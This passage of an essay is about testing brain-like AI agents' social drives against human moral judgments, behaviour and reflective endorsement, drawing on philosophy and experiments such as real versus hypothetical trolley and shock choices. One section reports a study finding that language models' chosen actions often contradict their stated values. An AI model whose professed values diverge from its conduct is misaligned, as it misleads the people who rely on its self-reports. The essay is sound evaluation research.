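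The patients' knowledge also has gaps. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports on 20 patients with damage in this region, nine with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A passer-by has to notice a stranger's distress, which a written case would describe. Someone who cares about strangers could therefore pass a judgment test and still walk past one in distress because he hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

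The timing of the damage also matters. Patients injured early in life can become violent, while those injured as adults generally do not, perhaps because they keep their old habits. EVR learned his morals with a healthy brain, whereas an agent built without Sympathy Reward would have to learn its morals without that drive. His case does not show that such an agent would develop ordinary morals.

### Language models that choose against their stated values

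Some language models already choose actions that don't match the values they state. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the values that models expressed with the actions they selected in cultural and social scenarios. The agreement rate for GPT-3.5-turbo was mostly below 0.25. The highest rate for any model was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini.

Both models are now old, and the researchers call for further validation, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The models also chose actions in described scenarios, which is closer to making hypothetical choices than to acting with real consequences. And language models learn mainly from text, not from drives of the kind Byrnes has in mind. Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of inferring an artificial agent's choices from the values it professes.

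### How judgments could test a drive-based agent

Passing a judgment test therefore does not show that a drive is present. An agent that says people should help strangers may say so because a stranger's pain bothers it, or only because the adults who raised it said the same. Its answer also doesn't show how much it would give up to help, as the choices in Crockett's experiment did.

Defenders of the judgment standard can reply that a designer wants an agent that has a working drive and has also learned norms as people do. Judgment data are the obvious way to check that learning. Suppose an agent with strong Sympathy Reward concluded that keeping people on heroin drips was admirable because they enjoyed it. The tester would want to know this before the agent could act on it. Judgments may also be evidence about Approval Reward, if that drive leads people to adopt the norms of those they admire.

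On this view, cultural variation helps the tester. Two agents with the same drives, raised in different simulated cultures, should disagree about some of the things that people from different cultures disagree about. If they agreed on everything, the tester would suspect that the programmers had hard-coded the answers.

The tester would also need to control what the agent had heard. If its simulated parents had recited the right answers, it could pass from memory, as Delphi might. The tester could ask about situations that never came up in the agent's childhood, and raise a second agent in the same surroundings without Sympathy Reward. If both agents gave the same verdicts, the tester could learn nothing about the drive from them. If only the agent with Sympathy Reward judged as people do, the drive would have affected what it learned.

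A tester could ask an agent whether wearing pajamas to a restaurant is as forbidden as hitting a waiter there. Cima and colleagues cite earlier findings that adult psychopaths typically treat wearing the pajamas as no less forbidden, whereas healthy adults distinguish the two. Those studies used scenarios designed for children, so the finding may not hold for adult versions. But an agent that had memorized a list of forbidden acts might make the same mistake.

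Another method separates knowing a norm from accepting it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both their personal standards and their understanding of what society accepts. An artificial agent could answer both questions. If it predicted society's judgments well but its own differed, it would have learned the norms without adopting them.

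The example of the protester who changes her mind about abortion suggests a way to test whether an agent's judgments are connected to its motives. The tester could give the agent evidence that something it considers harmless, such as a game it enjoys, frightens another agent. Once the agent says that playing the game is wrong, the tester could offer no reward for stopping and watch whether it plays less. An agent that changed its verdict but kept playing as much would resemble the amoralist, though the tester could discover this only by watching its behavior.

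## The case for matching what people would endorse on reflection

The man who hurried past the stranger says that people ought to stop, so his behavior conflicts with his judgment. Under the third standard, he settles the conflict himself. The target is what he would stand by having done once he knew the facts and had thought calmly about that afternoon.

Reflection may correct both a person's conduct and his verdicts. Suppose a man believes one should stop for someone who needs help, but he walks past. If he concludes on reflection that he should have stopped, the tester can discard the lapse. Suppose he also says that a good son calls his mother every day, but he calls his only on Sundays. When he thinks about it, he doesn't wish he had called more often, and he realizes that he was repeating something his aunts say. Matching his behavior would mean passing by and calling on Sundays, while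 matching his judgments would mean stopping and calling every day. Matching what he endorses on reflection would mean stopping and calling on Sundays, and many designers would prefer that combination.

Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind theories that define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed. One is that something can't be good for people if it could never motivate them. The other is that people's motives improve when they understand the facts. Both intuitions also support testing artificial social drives against what people would endorse on reflection. Behavior data show what motivated people, including when they were ignorant or confused, while judgment data may contain opinions that would never motivate anyone. Conduct that people would endorse on reflection is supposed to be conduct that informed people could want.

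### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of how people can want something and wish they didn't. Course notes from Pomona College set out his definitions:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
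- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt explains the difference between second-order desires and second-order volitions with a doctor who treats addicts. The doctor wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand what his patients go through, but he doesn't want to take it. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to lead him to act.

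On the steps, the man wanted both to help and to be on time. He acted on the desire to be on time, so that desire was his will. If he now wishes the desire to help had moved him instead, he has a second-order volition. In Frankfurt's terms, a tester who adopts the endorsement standard is looking for what people would do if their wills matched their second-order volitions. Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures and what free will is, so this use of his account is an extrapolation.

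In Frankfurt's best-known example, two addicts both take a drug. One wants to act on his desire to abstain but takes the drug anyway. The other never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt calls the second addict a "wanton", a term he also applies to all nonhuman animals and young children. A record of how often each man takes the drug would not reveal this difference. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict who is delighted to be addicted, so people can endorse conduct that a designer would not admire.

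If a simulated agent were a wanton, meaning it had no second-order volitions, it would have no endorsements to compare with human ones. A tester could check for these volitions without relying on what the agent says. After the agent has hurried past someone, the tester could let it give something up in exchange for a change that makes stopping easier next time, such as an earlier start. An agent that makes this trade behaves somewhat like a smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes.

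But it isn't clear why a second-order desire should count for more than a first-order one. A boy whose family runs a slaughterhouse might pity the animals and wish he didn't, because his father has taught him to be ashamed of pity. His second-order volition is to be moved less by pity, and a tester who adopted it as the target would make the agent's sympathy too weak. The boy might also have a third-order desire to stop caring what his father thinks, and this series of higher-order desires has no obvious end.

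Frankfurt answered that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by committing decisively to one desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this was arbitrary. Peeters writes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later accepted that his idea of decisive commitment was flawed and called it "terribly obscure".

### What an ideal advisor knows

Another response is to improve the person who does the endorsing. If the boy knew more about animals and about why his father despises pity, he might stop wishing his own pity away. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an improved version, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and never errs in choosing means to his ends. He also has full information about the laws of nature and A's body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history. Railton then asks what A+ would want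 A to want if he were in A's actual situation.

The question concerns A's situation because A+ may need different things. For example, A+ already has all the information there is, so he doesn't want more, but he might want A to seek some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows this and also how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear fluids. He would still want Lonnie to want them. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus's opinion only reflects.

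If a man's drives help determine what his advisor would want for him, the advisor's answer carries information about those drives. This gives some support for using endorsement to test drives, although the answer would also depend on much else about the man. Railton does not draw this conclusion.

Railton also thinks that people already give weight to what they would want if they knew more. If a woman became vividly convinced that, with full information, she would not want to have a certain desire, she would presumably count that against acting on it, though the desire might remain.

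However, A+ advises on what is good for A, which Railton distinguishes from what is morally right. If the man would lose his job by stopping for the stranger, an advisor might want him to keep walking. Railton even allows that some people may, by their nature, need something cruel to flourish. A tester who wants to know about kindness should therefore ask "What would you stand by having done?" rather than "What would have been best for you?" People sometimes knowingly accept a loss for someone else's sake and may stand by it afterward.

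Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines value more generally. On his rough definition, values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with them. Lewis's conditions improve people's imagination, whereas Railton's also improve their knowledge and reasoning.

Lewis's definition leaves open who "we" are, so a tester who followed it would have to decide whose dispositions count. Railton's account gives each person their own advisor, which would lead a tester to expect endorsements to vary from person to person. Lewis also admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed. This matters more for artificial agents than for humans because a designer can change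 an agent's dispositions by rewriting its drives.

### Settings for an actual reflection

A tester cannot turn a volunteer into A+, but can supply some facts, allow some time and remove some distractions, and must decide how far to go with each. Railton and Lewis did not design experiments, so the settings below, and their effects on the passer-by, are inferences.

The tester has to decide what information to give the man. If he learns that a nurse reached the stranger a minute later, he may decide that he was right to keep his appointment. If he learns only what he could have found out at the time, he may wish that he had stopped. Telling him about the nurse gives him the truth, but limiting him to what he could have known prevents him from using luck as an excuse. Philosophers also differ on how much information to require. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton and the Victorian philosopher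 Henry Sidgwick both call for full or perfect information, while Richard Brandt requires only established facts.

Longer reflection may give a different answer from shorter reflection. Suppose a man hurries past someone in distress on his way to work and regrets it that evening. A week later, he decides he did nothing wrong, because he passes someone in distress most mornings and would lose his job if he stopped for all of them. After a month, he may notice how convenient that conclusion was. He gets better at both reasoning and making excuses over time, so the tester can't tell from the sequence of answers which one to record.

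Calm seems necessary because people say things in anger or panic that they later take back, but too much calm can remove the effect of the drive being tested. Sympathy Reward works by making another person's distress unpleasant, and that effect is gone if the man is so calm that the thought of the stranger no longer bothers him. Railton's A+ has vivid as well as complete knowledge, so a tester who followed Railton might show the man a film of the stranger in pain. The man might endorse hurrying past when he is relaxed but regret it after the film.

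Other people may change the answer too. The man may forgive himself if he reflects alone, but not if he talks to his wife, who is appalled. She may point out something he had missed, or he may want her to think well of him. Having him reflect alone would remove the pressure to please her but also her arguments, and people usually work out what they think partly by talking to others.

Finally, somebody has to decide when the reflection is complete. If the man decides, he may stop at the first comfortable answer. A tester may stop him once he gives the answer she expected, and the data will then reflect her morals instead of his. A fixed rule would be safer, such as stopping when he has given the same answer three weeks in a row. Even so, the result could depend on whether he heard about the nurse before or after he saw the film. Railton hopes that the order in which people learn facts makes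 no difference in the end, but he calls this a "big 'if'".

With only two options for each of these five choices, there are 32 ways to run the reflection. A tester who tried all of them and reported one could probably find support for almost any setting of Sympathy Reward. A tester would therefore need to choose the conditions before seeing any answers, and would be wise to choose several sets.

The simulated agent would need to reflect under the same conditions as the humans, but a brain-like agent keeps learning while it reflects. A week of thinking about the stranger, with bursts of reward for only some thoughts, might give it new desires. Humans have a version of this problem. Railton points out that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses.

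### Letting people revise their choices

Economists have measured something close to reflective endorsement in choices between gambles. They usually assume that rational choices obey certain rules. Under one rule, transitivity, somebody who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also prefer apples to plums. Many people break such rules. They may do so by mistake, which would make their choices a poor guide to what they want, or they may have good reasons. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people often continued to break one of these rules after reading arguments for it, and many researchers concluded that these choices were not mistakes.

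Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked laboratory participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with incentives to answer truthfully. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with axioms they had picked, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes correlated with response times and with measures of cognition, so a tester might have other signs that a choice was a mistake besides the person's decision to revise it.

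In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), participants could also keep their choice and withdraw their endorsement of an axiom after seeing what it required of them. This suits the endorsement standard well because the method does not assume that the rule is right and the choice wrong, so either revision counts as reflection.

The same paper counts only a handful of experiments of this kind since 2010 and notes that both main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". A participant who has just heard a rule explained may guess that the researcher approves of it. How researchers present the options may also matter. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment on whether people are more or less likely to regard their choices as mistakes when they can easily see how the outcomes of two lotteries are related. It counts people as mistaken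 if they break an axiom and then revise their lottery choices to comply with it.

All of these experiments concern lotteries. Nobody in them helps or harms anyone else, so they do not show how people would revise a choice to hurt a stranger.

Crockett's task, in which people traded money against electric shocks, would be a natural place to try the method. Suppose a participant accepts the rule that she should not cause a stranger pain for less money than she would need to take the same pain herself. In the task, however, she requires 30p for each extra shock to herself but only 20p for each extra shock to the stranger. If she were offered an amount between 20p and 30p per shock, she would shock the stranger but not herself, which breaks her rule.

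The tester could show her the conflict and let her change either price, drop the rule or leave everything as it is. If she raised the stranger's price to 30p, her harm-aversion parameter κ for the stranger would rise from about 0.17 to about 0.23, and the ratio of the stranger's price to her own from 0.67 to 1. Because the researchers would carry out one of the revised choices at the end, she would have to pay for changing her mind. That would make her endorsement much harder to dismiss as idle talk than the passer-by's regret, for which he pays nothing.

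One weakness of this design is that the decider might raise the stranger's price out of embarrassment. The choices in Crockett's experiment were secret, but here she would have to review them with somebody who knows what she chose. The tester could have a computer present the conflicts and keep the revisions secret too, although the rule itself might still make her feel judged.

### Whether the reflective self speaks for the person

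Philosophers have questioned whether people have any reason to listen to their ideal advisors. Rosati (1995) describes ideal advisor theories as an attempt to overcome people's limited perspectives by letting them know what each of their possible lives would be like. She doubts that someone with this knowledge would still be enough like the original person for the advice to have authority. David Sobel raised the related question of whether anyone could hold all this knowledge at once. For example, a woman might have lived as a nun or as a gambler, but nobody who remembers years of gambling can know what convent life is like for someone who has never placed a bet.

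These objections are weaker when the reflection is modest. After a week's thought and a few extra facts, the passer-by is still recognizably himself. But he can still be ignorant or confused, so the tester loses the main advantage of an ideal advisor. Railton tries to keep the advisor, whom he calls A+, close to the original person by asking what the advisor would want in that person's place, but concedes that A+ may be unable to set aside entirely the desires that come with being idealized.

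Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what justifies improving the conditions under which people respond. Better conditions are useful when they help people see what is there, as daylight shows the color of a coat more accurately. If value depends on people's responses, however, there is no independent fact about value for better conditions to reveal, so it is unclear why an informed and calm response should count for more than an ordinary one.

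Sobel replied that defenders of such theories have their own reason to prefer informed desires, because an informed desire is for the thing as it really is. Lonnie, for example, wants a drink that will make him feel better, and milk won't. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch answered that the challenge still stands.

A tester needs a reason to prefer reflective answers, though not a theory of value. If she prefers them because reflection makes people kinder, she already has a standard of kindness and could apply it directly to the agent, which may be what an acceptance test requires. If she prefers them because reflection reveals the underlying drive, she needs evidence that it removes the effects of hurry and confusion without changing sympathy. The revised lottery choices don't provide that evidence, because they show that people change their minds but not which drive moved them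 before or after.

Economists have had a similar dispute over correcting people's choices. Some treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Critics call this "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside an outer psychological shell. Correcting the errors would then reveal that agent's true preferences. They deny that psychology gives any reason to believe such an agent exists.

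The objection applies to the passer-by. In Byrnes's model, conduct comes from a learner and its drives, and nothing in the model corresponds to a wiser inner self. The model therefore gives a tester no reason to expect that subtracting the passer-by's hurry, embarrassment and wandering attention would uncover a definite amount of concern for strangers. The passer-by may have no settled view about strangers until somebody asks him to form one, in which case reflection creates the answer that the tester thinks it reveals.

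The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed the criticism, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’*. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification does not need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had to deal with such a misfit between a rule they accepted and a choice they made. A tester could ask the passer-by to do the same without assuming that he already had the answer. But he could make his attitudes fit by resolving to stop for strangers or by deciding that he need not, and consistency alone does not favor either.

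In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what people should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value, and considers what happens when idealizations disagree. This view had been roughly his own best guess, but he thinks it faces problems of circularity and indeterminacy. He also thinks that, without strong empirical assumptions, it is poorly suited to provide a privileged and authoritative standard.

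The man's reflections would disagree if he regretted hurrying past after watching the film but not after learning about the nurse. A tester could ask him which reflection he trusts more, but he has to answer in some mood and with some set of facts, so she would need to choose those too. Railton suggests that full information might largely determine what someone wants, because people whose beliefs become more alike tend to develop more similar desires. But he calls this another big "if", and no tester can provide full information anyway.

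A tester could instead run the reflection under several settings and use only the answers that stay the same in all of them. The man would probably be ashamed of having robbed the stranger whether or not he had watched the film, and whether he had thought about it for an hour or a month, so she could test the agent against that judgment. His answer about whether he should have stopped on his way to an appointment depends on the settings, so she would have no single answer for the agent to match.

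## How far judgments predict conduct when the stakes are real

A tester would hardly need to choose between judgment data and behavior data if people did what they say is right. A woman who says it is wrong to hurt a stranger for money would also turn the money down, and the tester could use whichever data were cheaper to collect. Psychologists have tested how closely people's conduct matches their judgments by giving them choices with real consequences and comparing their decisions with answers about imagined choices.

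People's answers about what they would do can predict the overall level of conduct, so that if 80% say they would stop for a stranger, about 80% do. They can also predict how people rank, so that those who say they would give more do give more than others, even if everyone exaggerates. A tester needs the level to set the strength of Sympathy Reward, and the ranking to study why people differ. In the second case, the tester could correct for exaggeration if it were always about the same size.

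### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, turned the trolley problem into a choice students had to make in a laboratory. Each student came in alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterward.

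In the laboratory, 192 students made this choice, while another 83 read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button. Among the readers, 34% said they would not press it, compared with 16% who did not press it in the laboratory.

The students had also rated, for ten written dilemmas, how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save several. Those who went to the laboratory gave their ratings a week or two beforehand. The ratings predicted what the 83 readers said they would do about the mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no link. For the students who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Questionnaires about empathy, psychopathic traits and the importance of being moral didn't predict the real choice either.

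The ratings did predict how students felt. Students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable. Among students who pressed the button, those who approved more pressed it sooner. Students with more empathy for animals felt more uncomfortable but did not choose differently.

Sympathy may still affect conduct. A mouse was going to suffer whatever the student did, so a student who cared a great deal about mice had strong reasons both to press the button and to dread pressing it. The choice shows how people weigh one victim against five, whereas Crockett's harm-aversion parameter measures what they would give up to prevent suffering, which is closer to what a tester of Sympathy Reward wants to know.

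The students were also, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would come. Only 12 said they were certain, and leaving them out did not change the results, but students who thought the shocks were probably fake did not face quite the stakes the researchers intended. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and all the participants were students from one university.

### What the critics disputed

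In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected that nobody in the experiment said whether it was right to shock the single mouse. The readers answered "Would you press the button?", a question about a hypothetical choice. Participants did give moral judgments in the ten dilemmas, but about other acts. The experiment therefore cannot show that anyone acted against their own judgment of the act.

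Ratings of the ten dilemmas only weakly predicted even what readers said they would do. In their reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) convert the odds ratio of 2.14 into a correlation of roughly 0.21, which means the ratings accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Some of the difficulty in predicting the real choice may therefore come from differences between dilemmas about runaway trolleys and a choice about caged mice, rather than from differences between what people say and what they do.

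Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior*, questioned the statistics. A significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in another do not show that the links differ, because both could reflect the same modest effect. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. Their Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly data favor one hypothesis over another, was 3.47 in favor of no difference, which is weak evidence.

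Bostyn and Roets accepted the point but replied that their study was much too small for this test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. Their laboratory sample, however, had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they found among the readers, so they stood by their conclusion that such dilemmas have little predictive value for behavior. They thought a different calculation favored a weaker link with real choices than with imagined ones, but conceded that neither calculation settled the matter.

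Plunkett and Greene, two other critics, reanalyzed the same data using the difference between each student's rating of sacrificing one person and their rating of refusing to. They found a marginally significant link between this difference and the student's real choice. Bostyn and Roets consider this measure flawed, partly because it gives the same score to someone who approves of both options and someone who approves of neither.

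These disputes leave the ranking uncertain. The link between judgments and real choices in this experiment was weak and may have been zero. The disputes do not affect the difference in level, because about twice as many students said they would leave the button alone as actually did.

### Shocks to human volunteers

Bostyn's group later repeated the experiment with human victims and many more participants, 794 across the two studies in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. Participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later, each met three people who were working with the researchers and had agreed to take real shocks. Two of them would receive a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that to redirect it, participants had to walk up to the third person, look them in the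 eye and press a button on their shoulder.

This time the earlier answers did predict the real choices, though not strongly. The study's abstract says they did so "moderately", while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Neither gives a figure. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, which would leave about 90% of the variation in choices unexplained.

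The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that a participant's first decision did not predict the second, which is compatible with two-thirds of them repeating it. If 80% of participants redirected the shock in each round and their two choices were independent, about a third would switch (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32).

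If one real choice doesn't predict the next, a questionnaire can hardly be expected to do better. A standard formula shows how unreliable measurements weaken a correlation:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. The ten dilemmas in the mouse study had a reliability of 0.86. To take two invented figures, suppose that a single act has a reliability of only 0.3 and that the true correlation between people's moral outlook and their typical conduct is 0.6. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about 0.3. *Beyond Trolleyology* makes the same general complaint. It calls the evidence that dilemma answers predict moral behavior "rather mixed" and points out that many studies measured the answers, the behavior or both only once.

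Yet some of the switching was systematic. A participant who shocks the single person first and the pair afterward, because the single person has already had a turn, is applying fairness consistently. A tester who recorded only the button presses would think the participant had changed their mind. For the same reason, a simulated agent should face a series of related choices. An agent that cares only about total pain would redirect the shock both times, and on the first round it would look the same as one that also cares about fairness.

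The participants could either sacrifice one person or refuse to, but their explanations were more varied. Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, so they spared the person sitting alone. Others did not want to be responsible and preferred to leave the outcome to fate. Two people who agree about sacrificing one to save two might therefore act differently, because their shared judgment doesn't cover something they both noticed in the room.

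### Keeping money while someone gets hurt

Participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from harming anyone. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people a financial reason to let someone be hurt. Each of 20 participants received £20 and went through 20 rounds in which another person was due to get a painful shock. In each round, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and paying the full £1 prevented it. At the end, a random multiplier could increase the remaining money to as much as £200. The participants had met the other person, who was working with the researchers, and they watched what they believed was live video of that person's hand. The video was a recording of real shocks.

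Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, and only 7% said they would keep anything. The participants who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept some.

The researchers asked 88 other people whether participants would inflict more or less harm when the choice was real, and 74% wrongly predicted less. As with the lost wallets, people's predictions would have misled a tester, this time by making participants seem kinder than they were.

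Some of the £11 gap may come from a change in the question. The description offered a stark choice between spending the £20 to prevent every shock and keeping the money at the other person's expense. In the real task, participants could pay 40p, let a weaker shock through and feel they had been fairly decent. The researchers also recruited the real group for a study of economic decisions, whereas the description mentioned a psychology experiment, though they doubt this could explain such a large difference.

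In a second study, FeldmanHall's team made the imagined choice more like the real one in three steps. One group read a fuller description. Another worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, knowing that the money and shocks were imaginary. A third group also met the other person and felt a sample shock. The amount people kept rose at each step. The 15 people in the third group kept about as much as those who had played for real money, although a fair-sized difference could go undetected in groups this small.

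This suggests that much of the gap came from how little information the short description contained. It also casts doubt on the simplest selfish explanation, that people give up their principles when they see real money, because people still behaved as if they wanted the money in the most realistic imagined version, where there was none.

FeldmanHall and colleagues did not ask participants whether keeping the money was wrong. Those who kept £12.52 may have thought it was wrong, or they may have decided that a few shocks were acceptable. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only if the same people both judge the act and choose whether to do it.

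### Judging and doing the same thing

In earlier experiments by Colman, Gold and Pulford, participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. In an imagined version, 91% of British participants and 73% of Chinese participants said they would do this, but 80% and 49% did when the choice was real. People were therefore less willing to make one child lose a meal when the choice was real, whereas in the mouse experiment they were more willing to sacrifice one mouse.

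| Choice | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five meals, British participants (Colman and colleagues) | 91% | 80% |
| The same choice, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |
| Average kept out of £20 while someone else gets shocks (FeldmanHall and colleagues) | £1.53 | £12.52 |

No single correction would convert the figures for imagined choices into the figures for real ones. Adding the 18 percentage points from the mouse study to people's hypothetical willingness to sacrifice one victim would predict real choices in the meal study less accurately than making no correction.

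The meals also differ from the shocks in ways that may matter. The orphanage would not have received these donations without the experiment, so the children gained meals overall whatever the participants did. Bostyn and Roets add that the children were on another continent and the meals were weeks away, so no participant had to watch a victim suffer.

In a further experiment with the orphanage, the researchers recorded participants' moral judgments as well as their actions. Participants saw an animation in which they could save the five meals by clicking a switch or, in a version based on the footbridge dilemma, by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. More people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photo, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many did each. Still, participants' judgments of what was right were related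 to what they did, and Colman and colleagues think moral judgments probably have some power to predict behavior.

Judgments can change when the situation becomes real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, staged a small game show in which people could lose their winnings, and asked what a player or a member of the audience should do. Being at the show, rather than reading about it, changed the pattern of "should" answers. Judgment data therefore depend partly on where people are when they judge.

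The most encouraging evidence for testers who hope to rely on answers comes from *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026). In this study, 301 people made trolley-style decisions about which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their answers to hypothetical life-and-death versions four to five years earlier were statistically significant predictors of these decisions, which suggests that the dilemmas measure something stable about a person. But a dollar is a small loss, and the decision-makers' own bonuses were safe, so they could follow their principles without losing money. Most of the sample also had unusually "dark" or "light" personalities, which could make the link stronger than it would be in the general population.

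### What the gap could be made of

One explanation is that people predict their own conduct poorly. Bialek et al. (2019) note that hardly anyone has had to decide whom to kill or save, so people have to rely on intuition to predict what they would do. Colman's group adds the "hot–cold empathy gap", George Loewenstein's term for people's failure, when calm, to appreciate how strong feelings will change what they want. People may also overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. Someone who expects pressing the button to be unbearable may say they wouldn't press it, then find in the laboratory that they can.

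If people's hypothetical choices differ from their real conduct mainly because they mispredict what they would do, those choices are a poor validation target. Moral judgments would be a better target because they aren't forecasts of conduct. A tester could also expect a simulated agent to make some mistakes in predicting its own conduct, because it too would have to learn from experience how it behaves in an emergency. If it predicted its conduct perfectly in situations it had never met, its learning would differ from ours in a way that testers would miss if they compared only acts.

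People may also answer less honestly than they act. Bostyn's group suggests that people use hypothetical answers to signal their virtue, which they can do without sacrificing anything. In Byrnes's terms, Approval Reward would then shape what people say more than what they do. This is a guess, but if it is right, the size of the gap between answers and acts would be evidence about Approval Reward. A tester could measure how much the gap shrinks when people answer anonymously and look for the same change in an agent.

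Missing context is the explanation with the best experimental support, because the gap between judgment and conduct narrowed when FeldmanHall's group added context. It would also be the most useful explanation for testers. If a sufficiently detailed imagined choice gives nearly the same result as a real one, researchers can learn about conduct in situations they could not ethically stage. They would need to check the detailed version against real choices in a few cases before trusting it in the rest. The agent would also need the same detail, since an agent that reads one sentence about a shock does not face the same choice as a person who has just felt one.

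Self-interest probably contributes when people have something to gain, but it can't explain the gaps for mice and meals, where the participants gained nothing either way. To the extent that self-interest matters, an agent with nothing to lose would look far kinder than the participants, even if its sympathy were only as strong as theirs.

People may also judge and choose through mental processes that are at least partly different. Tassy and three colleagues infer this in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), for which 240 people considered 24 dilemmas and answered either "Is it acceptable to…?" or "Would you do…?" How close they were to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable. Both questions were about imagined situations, so the result does not show how either kind of answer relates to conduct.

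Closeness matters for Sympathy Reward, which Byrnes expects to be stronger toward friends. If closeness affects people's judgments less than their choices, a tester who matched only judgments might build an agent that treats friends and strangers too much alike. Such an agent would not faithfully copy the human drive, though a designer may prefer an impartial one.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that psychologists have been too quick to infer separate processes from different answers. They think a single process could explain the mouse experiment if people in the laboratory had a lower threshold for pressing the button. They are not neutral, because Cohen has developed a rival single-process theory. Their explanation is easy to express in numbers.

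Suppose people's inclinations to press follow a bell curve, and each person presses when their inclination exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be about 0.41 standard deviations below the average inclination for 66% to press, as in the imagined choice, and about 0.99 below for 84% to press, as in the real one. Lowering the threshold by 0.58 standard deviations would therefore produce the whole difference, with no change in how much anyone cares about mice.

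A tester who accepted this model could keep one setting for the drive and use a second to convert imagined choices into real ones. If the processes are separate, no conversion would be reliable, and an agent that matched people's judgments would need a separate test of its conduct. The results for the mice fit either account, but they are the opposite of the results for the meals. A threshold that always moves the same way when a choice becomes real would not easily explain this difference, though the threshold might move differently for a shock than for a lost meal.

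To decide between these explanations, researchers need the same people to judge an act, predict whether they would do it and then face the choice. Yu and colleagues describe one common definition of moral hypocrisy as judging a decision wrong while making it oneself, which neither the mouse experiment nor the £20 experiment could detect. But in a study that tested the same people throughout, a participant who had just called an act wrong might avoid it to stay consistent.

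A tester could make three copies of a simulated agent so that answering one question doesn't affect its other responses. One copy would say whether the act is right, another would predict whether it would carry out the act, and the third would face the choice without being asked anything first. The tester could then compare the gaps between these responses with the gaps found in humans. An agent built on human drives should be more willing than it predicts to shock one mouse, and less willing than it predicts to take one child's meal. An agent that had only learned to give good answers would have no particular reason to err in both directions.

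## Whether a drive can be separated from weakness of will and circumstance

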